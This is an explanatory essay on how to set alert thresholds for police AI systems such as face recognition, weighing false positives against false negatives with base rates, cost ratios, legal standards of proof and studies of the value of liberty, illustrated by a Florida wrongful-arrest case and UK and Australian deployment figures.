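# Choosing error tradeoffs for AI systems whose mistakes lead to detention or violence

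## What a threshold does and who bears its errors

Police forces in many countries use artificial intelligence to suggest whom officers should stop, arrest or approach with weapons drawn. Some systems compare faces with photographs of wanted people, while others search camera footage for guns or sound recordings for gunfire. All of them sometimes flag the wrong person or event, or miss the right one. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after face recognition software listed him as a possible match for a man who tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Dillon spent the night in jail and prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf. A complaint gives one side of a case, but police video that News4JAX's *Fort Myers man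 sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) draws on shows the arrest.

### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

The investigating officer noted the software's result as a "93% match". A score is the number a system gives a person, image or event. Face recognition software turns each photograph into a string of numbers called a template, then compares two templates and produces a score that rises with their similarity.

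That number usually isn't a probability, though it looks like one. A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the people who score 70 per cent are the person sought. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, notes that each developer picks its own scale for similarity scores. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but one runs up to 19,000 and another from 2 to 3, and no standard governs the values. So nobody could tell from the 93 alone how likely it was that Dillon was the man in the footage.

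A threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert or someone acts. In live facial recognition, for example, police point cameras at a street or a station concourse, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people they want to find. Some British forces use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and disregard anything lower, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum threshold of 0.64 for the force's first deployments of the year. Neither figure applies to other products. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports tests of a rival system at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63.

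For each person who walks past, one of four things happens:

| | The system raises an alert | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is on the watchlist** | True positive | False negative: a wanted person walks on |
| **The person is not on the watchlist** | False positive: an alert against the wrong person | True negative |

Two rates describe the system itself. The true positive rate is the share of real targets that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Two further numbers depend on where the police use it: the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the people examined, and precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. (British police guidance has its own names, "true recognition rate" and "false alert rate", and divides false alerts by everybody who passes rather than by the people off the list.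 With so few listed people in any crowd, the two calculations give almost the same answer.)

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The figures below are invented for a crowd of one million people, 100 of whom are wanted.

| Threshold | Wanted people flagged | Wanted people missed | False positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
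| 0.80 | 40 | 60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 98% |
| 0.70 | 70 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 90 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

When the police lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, they find 30 more wanted people and get nine more false alerts, a tradeoff most people would probably accept. When they lower it from 0.60 to 0.50, they find eight more and get 900 more false alerts, over 110 for each extra person found. The number of false alerts per extra person rises because the wanted people still unflagged are the ones who look least like their stored photographs. To flag them, the police have to lower the threshold into the range where a great many strangers also score.

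Engineers plot this tradeoff as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar. The curve shows the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nobody, to the top right, where the system flags everybody. An uninformative score produces a straight diagonal between those corners, while a good score produces a curve that rises steeply near the left edge and then flattens. Watchlist systems operate very close to that edge, where the false positive rate is very low.

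Changing the threshold moves the police along the curve, but improving the curve itself requires a better algorithm or better pictures. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry among 12 million mugshots in 99.9 per cent of searches when the photographs were standardised and the subject cooperated, but accuracy falls sharply otherwise. The complaint in Dillon's case alleges that the search image was an officer's phone picture of a screen playing surveillance footage, with the face turned away and partly in shadow.

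Criminal investigators often search without any threshold. The software then returns a candidate list of the stored faces most similar to the search image, whether or not the offender is in the database. If he isn't, every name on the list is wrong. The analyst or detective reading the list has to decide how similar is similar enough. The complaint alleges that the sergeant who ran the Florida search passed on Dillon's name and score without those of the other candidates.

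For live systems, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the official guidance for British forces, leaves the acceptable number of false alerts to a senior person responsible for the deployment. It suggests a false alert rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in most situations, which is the bottom row of the table above. It also advises against maximizing the true recognition rate, because false alerts could become too many to manage. That reason concerns police workload, but the choice of threshold also has to account for the harm to people whom officers wrongly stop. Given a figure for the harm from each kind of error, a short formula yields the best setting.

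### Why a 99.99 per cent accurate system can be wrong half the time

In the 0.60 row of the table, cameras scan a million faces, 100 of them belonging to wanted people. The system correctly flags 90 of those 100. It also flags one in every 10,000 of the other 999,900 people, or about 100 false alerts. Officers therefore receive about 190 alerts, of which 90, or 47 per cent, are correct.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 99.99 per cent accurate. It leaves 99.99 per cent of innocent passers-by alone, and the share of all its decisions that are correct rounds to the same figure, since it makes about 110 mistakes in a million. Both calculations divide by the whole crowd, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is more than half.

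Overall accuracy is a particularly bad guide when targets are rare. A camera that was switched off would flag nobody, which would be correct for all 999,900 innocent people and wrong for all 100 wanted ones. Its accuracy would also be 99.99 per cent, slightly higher than the working system's.

Written out, with *b* for the base rate:

precision = (*b* × true positive rate) ÷ (*b* × true positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

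Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts. In a crowd of a million that includes 1,000 wanted people, the same cameras produce 900 correct alerts and the same 100 or so false ones, a precision of 90 per cent. With only ten wanted people, they produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, and precision falls to 8 per cent. The software is identical in all three places, so a police force can't assume that a precision figure from one deployment will hold at the next.

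Real deployments have done much better on false alerts than the invented one. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a trial from June to October 2026 produced 292 alerts from 1,380,882 faces, and nine of the alerts were incorrect. The force gives the error as 0.00065 per cent, which is nine divided by all the faces. Nine divided by the alerts is about 3 per cent, which is the figure that matters to a person an officer is approaching. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts among 2,077 in 2024–25, or about half of 1 per cent.

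A trial at London railway stations shows that the two measures can differ widely. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police began the trial in February 2026, and that by late September the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. That false match rate is lower than either of the other forces achieved. But *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match, so the precision was zero as far as anyone has confirmed. The spokesperson also described the threshold as deliberately high. It may have been high enough to miss wanted people, or hardly any of them may have come through the stations, and the alert counts fit both explanations.

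### From an alert to coercion

An alert affects the person it concerns only through the actions that follow. An officer may check the image, then stop, search, arrest and detain the person, and a court may eventually convict them. Officers can use force at almost any point, and some alerts, such as a report of a gun, may bring them with weapons already drawn. Coercion here means any of these actions, from the stop onwards, that the authorities impose on someone without consent.

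Police rules generally require a human decision at the first step. At the railway stations, an officer compares the camera image with the person in front of them and decides whether to speak to that person. The Western Australian Police Force tells the public that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. In effect, each step has its own threshold, and harsher steps ought to require more evidence.

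The harm from a false positive depends on when someone catches the error. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London cameras wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25. Officers did not stop four of them and questioned the other six for less than five minutes each. In Dillon's case, a judge signed a warrant. A single false positive rate would count all eleven errors equally.

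A correct alert doesn't necessarily justify much coercion either, because "true positive" means only that the system matched a face to the right person. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than half. At one deployment in Ilford, east London, in January 2026, the force recorded 12 alerts, all correct. Seven led to arrests and three to no action.

### Who bears the errors

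A film recommendation service makes the same two kinds of mistake when it recommends a dull film or leaves out a good one. The viewer signed up for the recommendations, bears both kinds of error, and can turn off a dull film after ten minutes.

With police alerts, the two kinds of error affect different people. A false positive affects a passer-by who never asked for the service, while a false negative may affect the next victim of the person the system missed, whom nobody can identify in advance. People can only partly opt out. The railway trial offers another route to those who would rather avoid the cameras, but people cannot avoid a search of stored photographs. The Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence pictures.

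Both errors can also occur in the same case, because when police looking for one offender settle on the wrong man, the offender is still free. The ACLU of Florida alleges that the Jacksonville Beach investigator did no further work on the case for about six months before he applied for Dillon's arrest warrant.

Each false alert affects a particular person, and the people wrongly flagged may not be a cross-section of the crowd. Eight of the ten false alerts in London concerned people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant, and it is hard to conclude more from ten cases.

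The harm can be undone only slowly, if at all. Dillon borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond, then faced months of prosecution on a charge of trying to lure a child before the charges were dropped. According to the complaint, his mugshot is still online, and people in his community still ask him about the case.

Many of the errors also go uncounted. The complaint lists fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. One happened in June 2021 and became public in April 2026, and another took more than three years to become public. The Florida database alone handles over 8,000 searches a month, so fifteen is a minimum, and dividing it by the number of searches would not give an error rate.

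Missed offenders leave even less trace. Live systems delete the facial data of anyone who triggers no alert, which protects innocent people's privacy but also erases the record of any wanted person the software failed to recognise. The London force's deployment log has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for wanted people the system missed. The College of Policing describes the one way to measure these misses, which is to put the faces of police staff on a test watchlist, send the staff past the cameras and count how many the system flags.

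## How costs and probabilities determine a threshold

Suppose an officer has a reliable estimate of the probability, *p*, that the man in front of her is the one she is looking for. Let C_FP be the harm of acting against the wrong man (a false positive) and C_FN the harm of leaving the right man alone (a false negative), measured in any common unit.

### The basic rule

If she acts, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting has an expected cost (the harm of the mistake multiplied by its probability) of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving him alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting does less harm on average when

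(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

act when *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to juries in 1968. His formula is the same one rearranged. Under it, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + Dg ÷ Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out the formula.

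The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative, so the unit used to measure the costs doesn't matter. If the ratio is *r*, the threshold is *r* ÷ (*r* + 1).

| Cost ratio | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (a false negative is ten times worse) | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 |

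The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that high stakes, a common defense of a high threshold for detention, don't justify one by themselves. A more serious charge makes it worse to release a guilty person as well as to detain an innocent one, and if both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold doesn't change. Higher stakes justify a higher threshold only if the harm of detaining an innocent person grows faster than the harm of releasing a guilty one.

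### Counting the good outcomes

The two-cost rule treats both correct outcomes as free. A fuller version gives a value, V, to each of the four outcomes: a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) and a false negative (FN). Acting is better when

*p* × V_TP + (1 − *p*) × V_FP > *p* × V_FN + (1 − *p*) × V_TN

which rearranges to

*p* > (V_TN − V_FP) ÷ [(V_TN − V_FP) + (V_TP − V_FN)]

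This has the same form as the basic rule, but the cost of a false positive is how much worse it is than leaving an innocent person alone, and the cost of a false negative is how much worse it is than catching the right person.

*Trial by Mathematics* (1971), in which the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe attacks this approach, includes a worked example. A juror assigns a value of 1 to the best outcome, convicting a guilty man, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent one. He values the other two outcomes by comparing them with gambles. If he would be equally happy with a certain acquittal of an innocent man or with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, that acquittal is worth 2/3. Suppose he values acquitting a guilty man at 1/2 in the same way. The formula then gives (2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 1/2), or 4/7, so he should convict if he puts the probability of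 guilt above about 57 per cent. If he had valued the two correct verdicts equally, at 1, the threshold would have been about 67 per cent.

Critics of Kaplan, including Tribe and the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, objected that his simpler formula assumes this equality. Günther (2026) defends the assumption for criminal trials in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that courts exist to give people what they deserve, and that correct convictions and correct acquittals do this equally well and have no cost. He also holds that a false conviction becomes more unjust as the sentence gets longer while a false acquittal doesn't, so more serious charges need more proof. On an illustrative scale where every three years in prison add one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder gives a cost ratio of 10 and a threshold of 0.91, while the threshold for theft is about 0.57. But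 Günther gets this result by leaving out crimes that a freed offender might go on to commit, which police looking for a dangerous man can hardly ignore.

Outside the courtroom, correct outcomes clearly do have costs. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use figures from a 1991 study of lead poisoning. A false positive cost $168 and a missed case $6,159. If those were the only costs, doctors should follow up when the probability of poisoning is at least 2.7 per cent. But a correct all-clear cost $63, and a correctly diagnosed patient still cost $4,361. A false positive therefore cost only $105 more than a correct all-clear, and a missed case $1,798 more than a correct diagnosis, which roughly doubles the threshold to 5.5 per cent.

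A police alert works the same way. Fewer than half of the Metropolitan Police's correct alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest. If officers would do nothing after finding the right person, a true positive is worth no more than a miss. V_TP − V_FN is then zero and the threshold rises to 1, so no probability of a correct match justifies the stop.

These values are hard to determine. Connolly's *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* (1987) reports that the threshold people give when asked how certain they need to be is quite different from the one implied by the values they assign to the four outcomes.

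### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The cost ratio of 10 usually comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many later writers put his ten into the formula and concluded that jurors should convict at 91 per cent. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that this is a mistake, because Blackstone's ten is an error ratio, the number of guilty people who escape (false negatives) for each innocent person who suffers (a false positive). A cost ratio compares the harm of one false positive with the harm of one false negative, and it does not limit how many of either will happen.

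Take 1,000 defendants and a court that applies the 0.909 threshold perfectly, with accurate probabilities.

| Defendants | Probability of guilt | Verdict | Innocent | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | Convict | 35 | 665 |
| 100 | 0.92 | Convict | 8 | 92 |
| 200 | 0.30 | Acquit | 140 | 60 |

The court convicts 35 + 8 = 43 innocent people and acquits 60 guilty ones. It therefore acquits about 1.4 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, far fewer than ten, even though it treats a false conviction as exactly ten times worse than a false acquittal.

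The court could get closer to Blackstone's ratio of ten to one by being stricter, but it would do worse by its own values. If it also acquits the 100 people at 0.92, it convicts 35 innocent people and frees 152 guilty ones, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. If a false conviction counts as ten units of harm and a false acquittal as one, the original verdicts cause 430 + 60 = 490 units of harm and the stricter ones cause 350 + 152 = 502. Acquitting everybody frees 817 guilty people and causes 817 units.

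The same threshold gives a different error ratio when the mix of cases changes. With 900 defendants at a 0.95 probability of guilt and 100 at 0.01, the court convicts 45 innocent people and acquits one guilty one. With 1,000 defendants at 0.90, it frees 900 guilty people and convicts nobody. DeKay says a 91 per cent threshold can produce any error ratio, depending on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent and on what share of the defendants are guilty. DeKay concludes that the goal of a particular error ratio should be dropped and that the probability threshold can stay.

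I think a police example makes the case even more clearly.

A force could raise its ratio of false negatives to false positives towards ten to one by adding to its watchlist people whose photographs are too poor for the cameras to match. Each of them would count as a false negative when they walked past a camera, but no innocent person would be any safer.

Blackstone's sentence can still serve as a rough statement of values. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, read such remarks by judges as estimates of the relative cost of the two errors, and propose that courts calculate a standard of proof from them. This is a legitimate use of the number ten, as long as nobody expects it to produce ten escapes for each false conviction. According to DeKay, the US Supreme Court has discussed both the ratio of costs and the ratio of errors but has never equated them or committed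 itself to Blackstone's ratio.

### Where the base rate comes in

The rule needs a probability, but evidence alone supplies only a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the person is the one sought than if not. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, warns against considering only one of the two probabilities in this ratio. Evidence that turns up in only 1 in 100 guilty cases still points towards guilt if it turns up in 1 in 1,000 innocent cases, because the likelihood ratio is 10. Evidence that turns up in 1 in 5 guilty cases and 4 in 5 innocent ones has a ratio of 0.25 and points towards innocence.

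Turning a likelihood ratio into a probability takes a starting point, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Kaplow uses the example of snow on New Year's Day. If the chance of snow is 25 per cent, the odds are 1 to 3. A weather report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance.

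In odds, the basic rule is to act when the odds exceed the cost ratio, *r*. With *b* for the base rate, this becomes

act when the likelihood ratio > *r* × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

In the invented crowd of a million people, 100 of whom are wanted, the odds against a given passer-by being wanted are 9,999 to 1. With a cost ratio of 10, the evidence has to be about 100,000 times more probable for a wanted person than for someone who is not wanted to meet the threshold. With 1,000 wanted people in the crowd the figure is about 10,000, and with ten it is about a million.

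The same crowd, sorted by score, shows which alerts meet that standard:

| Score | Wanted people | Strangers | Share correct | Likelihood ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 40 | 1 | 98% | 400,000 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 30 | 9 | 77% | 33,000 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 20 | 90 | 18% | 2,200 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 8 | 900 | 1% | 90 |

At a cost ratio of 10, only the top band qualifies. Each band needs its own check, because an average can hide a bad one. At a cost ratio of 5, the threshold is a probability of 83 per cent. Alerts above 0.70 are 88 per cent correct overall and seem to pass, but those between 0.70 and 0.80 are only 77 per cent correct. Acting on that band catches 30 wanted people but produces nine false positives, which at this ratio count as much as missing 45 wanted people.

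The same calculation can start from a threshold and work out the values that would justify it, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering. The College of Policing's suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces would put the threshold at 0.50 in this crowd. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.50 makes sense only if missing a wanted person is at least 112 times worse than a false alert. That ratio may be reasonable if an officer just glances at a screen and dismisses the false alert, but it is very hard to defend if officers make arrests on the alert.

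Kaivanto and Steel use a hypothetical, fairly weak tuberculosis test to show how far the base rate can move a threshold. They treat a missed case as 400 times worse than a false alarm throughout and vary only the prevalence. At the prevalence they use for the United States, the best cut-off flags about 2 per cent of healthy people. At Romania's it flags about 10 per cent, and at that of Lusaka province in Zambia 78 per cent. By the same logic, a police force should raise its threshold when it moves its cameras from a place where many wanted people pass to one where few do, even if its values and software stay the same.

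### Why the rule fails on a raw similarity score

Robert Dillon's 93 does not clear a threshold of 0.909, although it appears to, because the formula uses costs to set a threshold for a probability, and the 93 was not a probability.

Changing the scale of the scores can reverse a decision even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a developer squares every score on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of faces and the ROC curve stay the same, but 0.93 becomes 0.86, so a rule of "act above 0.909" now gives the opposite answer. On the commercial scale that runs from 2 to 3, every comparison would pass, including those between people who look nothing alike.

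Even on a single scale, the probability that an alert with a given score is correct changes with the base rate, as precision does. In the crowd with 100 wanted people, 77 per cent of alerts scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 were correct. If the crowd had ten wanted people, 25 per cent would be correct, and if it had 1,000, 97 per cent would be.

To use the rule, somebody has to calibrate the score by running many pairs of photographs through the software, some of the same person and some of different people, with images as poor as the ones police use. They then measure how often each kind of pair gets a given score. Dividing the frequency for same-person pairs by the frequency for different-person pairs gives the likelihood ratio, which is combined with the base rate to get the probability that two photographs with that score show the same person. The base rate has to come from the place where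 the police will use the system.

### Rules that do without a cost ratio

Many people would rather not assign a number to how bad a wrongful arrest is, and a threshold can be set without one. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed capping the false positive rate and then catching as many real targets as the cap allows. They proved that the best method is to flag cases in order of their likelihood ratio, highest first, until the false positive rate reaches the cap. The College of Policing's 1 in 1,000 limit is a cap of this type.

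A cap on the false alert rate is easy to state and audit. It doesn't depend on the base rate, however, so it doesn't control how often alerts are correct. At a cap of 1 in 1,000, about half of the hypothetical cameras' alerts are correct when the crowd contains 1,000 wanted people, compared with 1 per cent when it contains ten. The number of false alerts the cap allows also grows with the number of people scanned. It would have allowed about 1,380 in the Western Australian trial, which had nine.

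A cap on the false positive rate still implies a cost ratio. Kaivanto and Steel examine the 5 per cent cap that many sciences use. For a fairly accurate test, this cap minimises expected cost only when the cost ratio multiplied by the odds against the hypothesis equals 3.63. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, the cap implies that a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a false negative. If one in eleven is true, it implies that a false negative is nearly three times as bad as a false positive. Scientists can use the cap without holding either view.

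People who can't agree on the costs can also use minimax, which means choosing the threshold whose worst case is least bad. Suppose senior officers agree only that a false alert is between one and ten times as bad as missing a wanted person, which counts as a harm of 1. With a threshold of 0.80, the cameras miss 60 wanted people and raise one false alert, so the worst case is 60 + 10 = 70. With 0.70, they miss 30 and raise ten false alerts, so the worst case is 30 + 100 = 130, and the minimax choice is 0.80.

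If the harm of a false alert is instead fixed at 1 and the harm of a missed offender varies between 0.1 and 1, the range of cost ratios is the same. But the worst-case harm is now 61 at a threshold of 0.80 and 40 at 0.70, so minimax picks 0.70. The officers can't use the minimax rule without deciding which harm they are unsure about.

Minimax gives an even odder result when the base rate is unknown, because it guards against every possible crowd, including one in which everybody is wanted. With a cost ratio of 10 it picks 0.50, the lowest threshold in the table, which would produce a thousand false alerts in the ordinary crowd. Abrams (2025), in *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors*, proposes a more cautious test for trials, which asks whether any starting probability the factfinder considers reasonable would leave enough doubt. For cameras, this would mean using the lowest plausible number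 of wanted people. If that number is ten, even alerts above 0.80 are only 80 per cent correct, which is too low to act on with a cost ratio of 10.

### The right not to be traded off

All of these rules allow harm to an innocent person if the harm does enough good elsewhere or stays under a limit. Some people reject that outright. Tribe argues that a trial should treat the accused as an end in himself, which means "refusing to sacrifice him to the interests of others". He accepts that juries make mistakes, but he sees a great difference between a system that convicts one innocent man in a hundred despite every jury's best efforts and one that instructs juries to aim for that rate.

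Taken literally, a right never to be put at risk would forbid every arrest, since no arrest rests on complete certainty. In a weaker version, the evidence against a person must reach some minimum before the authorities may coerce him, and benefits to other people can't lower that minimum. If missing a violent offender is ten times worse than a wrongful arrest, the cost rule permits arrest at a probability of 9 per cent, and ten of every eleven people arrested at that level would be innocent. A defender of the minimum would reject such arrests. Günther's theory has a minimum of this kind, because it never allows a conviction when innocence is more likely than guilt. But the rights view doesn't provide a way to set the number. One half is a natural minimum for a conviction, but nobody thinks an officer needs a probability of 50 per cent before taking a second look at a photograph.

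Tribe also objects to the values themselves. He argues that the harm of a wrongful conviction depends on how it came about, since nobody would equate lynching an innocent man with mistakenly convicting him after a fair trial. It may also depend on how sure the jury was. Convicting an innocent man when the jury is 57 per cent sure of his guilt seems worse than convicting him when it is 95 per cent sure. Tribe argues that if costs shift with the probability in this way, the formula could produce more than one threshold.

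DeKay answers the last point for the case where, as the probability of guilt rises, the cost of convicting an innocent person falls linearly and the cost of acquitting a guilty one rises linearly. The expected cost of acquitting minus the expected cost of convicting is then a quadratic function of the probability. This function is negative at 0 and positive at 1, and a quadratic can cross zero only once between two such points, so there is a single threshold. If the probability affects both costs equally, the threshold is the one in the standard formula. The proof covers only linear changes, but those are the ones Tribe raised.

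The point about process is harder to answer, and it seems largely right for AI systems. A wrongful stop after an officer has carefully checked the image is a different wrong from one in which she simply followed the alert. The cost figures can reflect this difference, but only if whoever sets them knows how officers will behave. Tribe's unease about announcing an acceptable risk has less force here, because he was worried about a jury telling a defendant that it would accept a measured chance of his innocence. An alert system has a threshold whether or not anyone announces it, so a police force that declines to discuss the number still imposes the risk.

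### Laudan and the risk to the public

The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012), calls the preoccupation with false convictions myopic. He wants to compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with the same person's risk of becoming the victim of someone a court falsely acquitted. Kaplow quotes an earlier version of this comparison by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked whether citizens had more to fear from the errors of the courts or from new crimes by guilty people the courts let go.

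Laudan's comparison is a useful reminder that missing an offender can do harm, and the formula can account for this, since harm to future victims belongs in C_FN. The comparison works best when everybody runs both risks, because a lower threshold might then benefit each person on balance, without sacrificing anyone for others. Face recognition doesn't spread the risks this evenly. People whose photographs are in a police database, or who live where the cameras are, run a higher risk of a false match than other people, though both groups may gain equally from an arrest. How the burden falls on different groups is a separate problem.

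The comparison is also incomplete when the mistake concerns identity. A wrongful arrest can leave the real offender free, in which case the false positive also causes the harm of a false negative. Part of the danger that Laudan attributes to leniency should therefore be counted against wrongful arrest too.

### When the threshold changes what people do

Kaplow's more basic objection in *Burden of Proof* is that the cost rule is meant to sort a fixed set of guilty and innocent people as well as possible. But people respond to the chance of punishment, so the threshold also affects how many of them offend. A lower threshold deters some harmful acts, but it also leads some people to give up harmless activities that might get them into trouble.

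In his example, lowering the threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, say 105. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains 195 for each person deterred. The expected penalty for an innocent act that resembles the harmful one also rises, from 10 to 12, and people who would have gained about 11 from the innocent act give it up. The lower threshold is therefore beneficial if it discourages fewer than about 18 innocent acts for each harmful act it deters. The calculation doesn't use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

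A stricter threshold can therefore increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 crimes lead to 1,000 investigations, and 2 per cent of these end in the conviction of an innocent person, for a total of 20 false convictions. If a stricter threshold cuts that rate to 1.8 per cent but weakens deterrence, so that crimes and investigations rise to 1,150, there are about 21 false convictions. Kaplow claims only that this effect is plausible in some settings.

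Other models give false positives a bigger role. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, start from the standard economic prediction that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. In this theory, what deters a potential offender is how much committing the crime would raise his chance of punishment, and false convictions reduce that difference. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, build a model on the same difference and find that crime is lowest when the rule sets the same threshold on the strength of the evidence for everyone, regardless of their group's base rate. Nobody can change his group's base rate by behaving well, so punishing people partly because of it gives them less reason to obey the law.

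Minimising crime alone, however, is a dangerous goal. Nurhan and Short (2026) run a similar model with invented but plausible numbers in *Modelling crime response to deterrence*. When the objective includes the harm of punishing innocent people, the best threshold is a 56 per cent probability of guilt. At that threshold, 20 per cent of people commit crimes and the court punishes 2 per cent of innocent people. When the court cares only about crime and the penalty stays the same, the threshold drops to 19 per cent. The share of people who commit crimes then falls by one percentage point, to 19 per cent, and the share of innocent people punished rises to 18 per cent.

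Kaplow admits that his approach requires a lot of information. It has seven components, including how many people are close to the point of offending, and he says the evidence needed for practical recommendations isn't readily available. He also says that the approach matters less for some decisions. When the purpose is to regulate what happens next, as when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient or an agency decides whether to approve a drug, the best rule is again to weigh the probability against the harms and benefits of each outcome.

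Most police alerts are closer to the doctor's decision than to a verdict. An officer who stops a man with an outstanding warrant, or approaches someone who may have a gun, is mainly trying to affect what that person does next, and the cost rule suits that purpose. Cameras in public places can still have a chilling effect, because people who expect the software to misidentify them may stay away from a market or a demonstration. Counts of false alerts don't include these people, so their loss should be added to the cost of a low threshold, along with the harm to the people whom officers stop.

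## Estimating the cost of a wrongful detention and of a missed offender

The formula requires the harm of each error in a common unit, or at least the ratio between them. Economists who study crime usually measure harm in money. In a method called contingent valuation, they ask people what they would pay to avoid a burglary and treat the answer as the burglary's cost. But a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm, and people give erratic answers when asked to price something that isn't sold. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson therefore asked people to compare jail with crime directly instead.

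### Days in jail as a unit of harm

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson ask how dangerous an arrested person must be before a court may jail him to protect the public. The US Supreme Court allows this when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but it has never said how much danger is enough.

Stevenson describes the survey on the UVA Law podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim, so that they had both in mind. Then they chose between spending a month in jail and being burgled. If they chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. Finally, they said how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the burglary, and they did the same for a robbery and a serious assault. The questions were always about the respondent's own life,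 because Stevenson expected that people asked about "George" going to jail would assume he had done something bad and care less about his suffering.

In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson report that the median survey respondent thought a burglary was as bad as one day in jail, a robbery as bad as three days and a serious assault as bad as a month. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

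These figures make preventive detention very hard to justify. About 2.5 per cent of the people whom one widely used risk assessment tool places in its highest risk group are arrested for a violent offense within a month. Jailing 200 of them for a month would prevent about five violent crimes. If each crime is as bad as a month in jail, the detention does 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

Stevenson and Mayson count the harm of pretrial detention in full whether or not the person would have offended, because someone awaiting trial is legally innocent. The basic rule counts no harm from detaining someone who would have offended. Let D be the harm of the detention and H the harm of the crime it would prevent. In the four-outcome version of the formula, the threshold becomes D ÷ (D + H − D), which simplifies to D ÷ H. A court could jail someone for a day to prevent a serious assault if the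 probability of the assault were above 1 in 30. For a month's detention the threshold is 1, so even a certain assault would only just justify it.

The calculation assumes that 30 days in jail are 30 times as bad as one. The first day could easily be worse than the tenth, and the thirtieth could be the day someone loses their home. The method also doesn't work for the most serious crimes. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves out murder because "most everyone would agree to a lifetime" in jail to avoid it. It also leaves out rape and domestic violence. All three are among the crimes a police force would most want to count when it sets a threshold.

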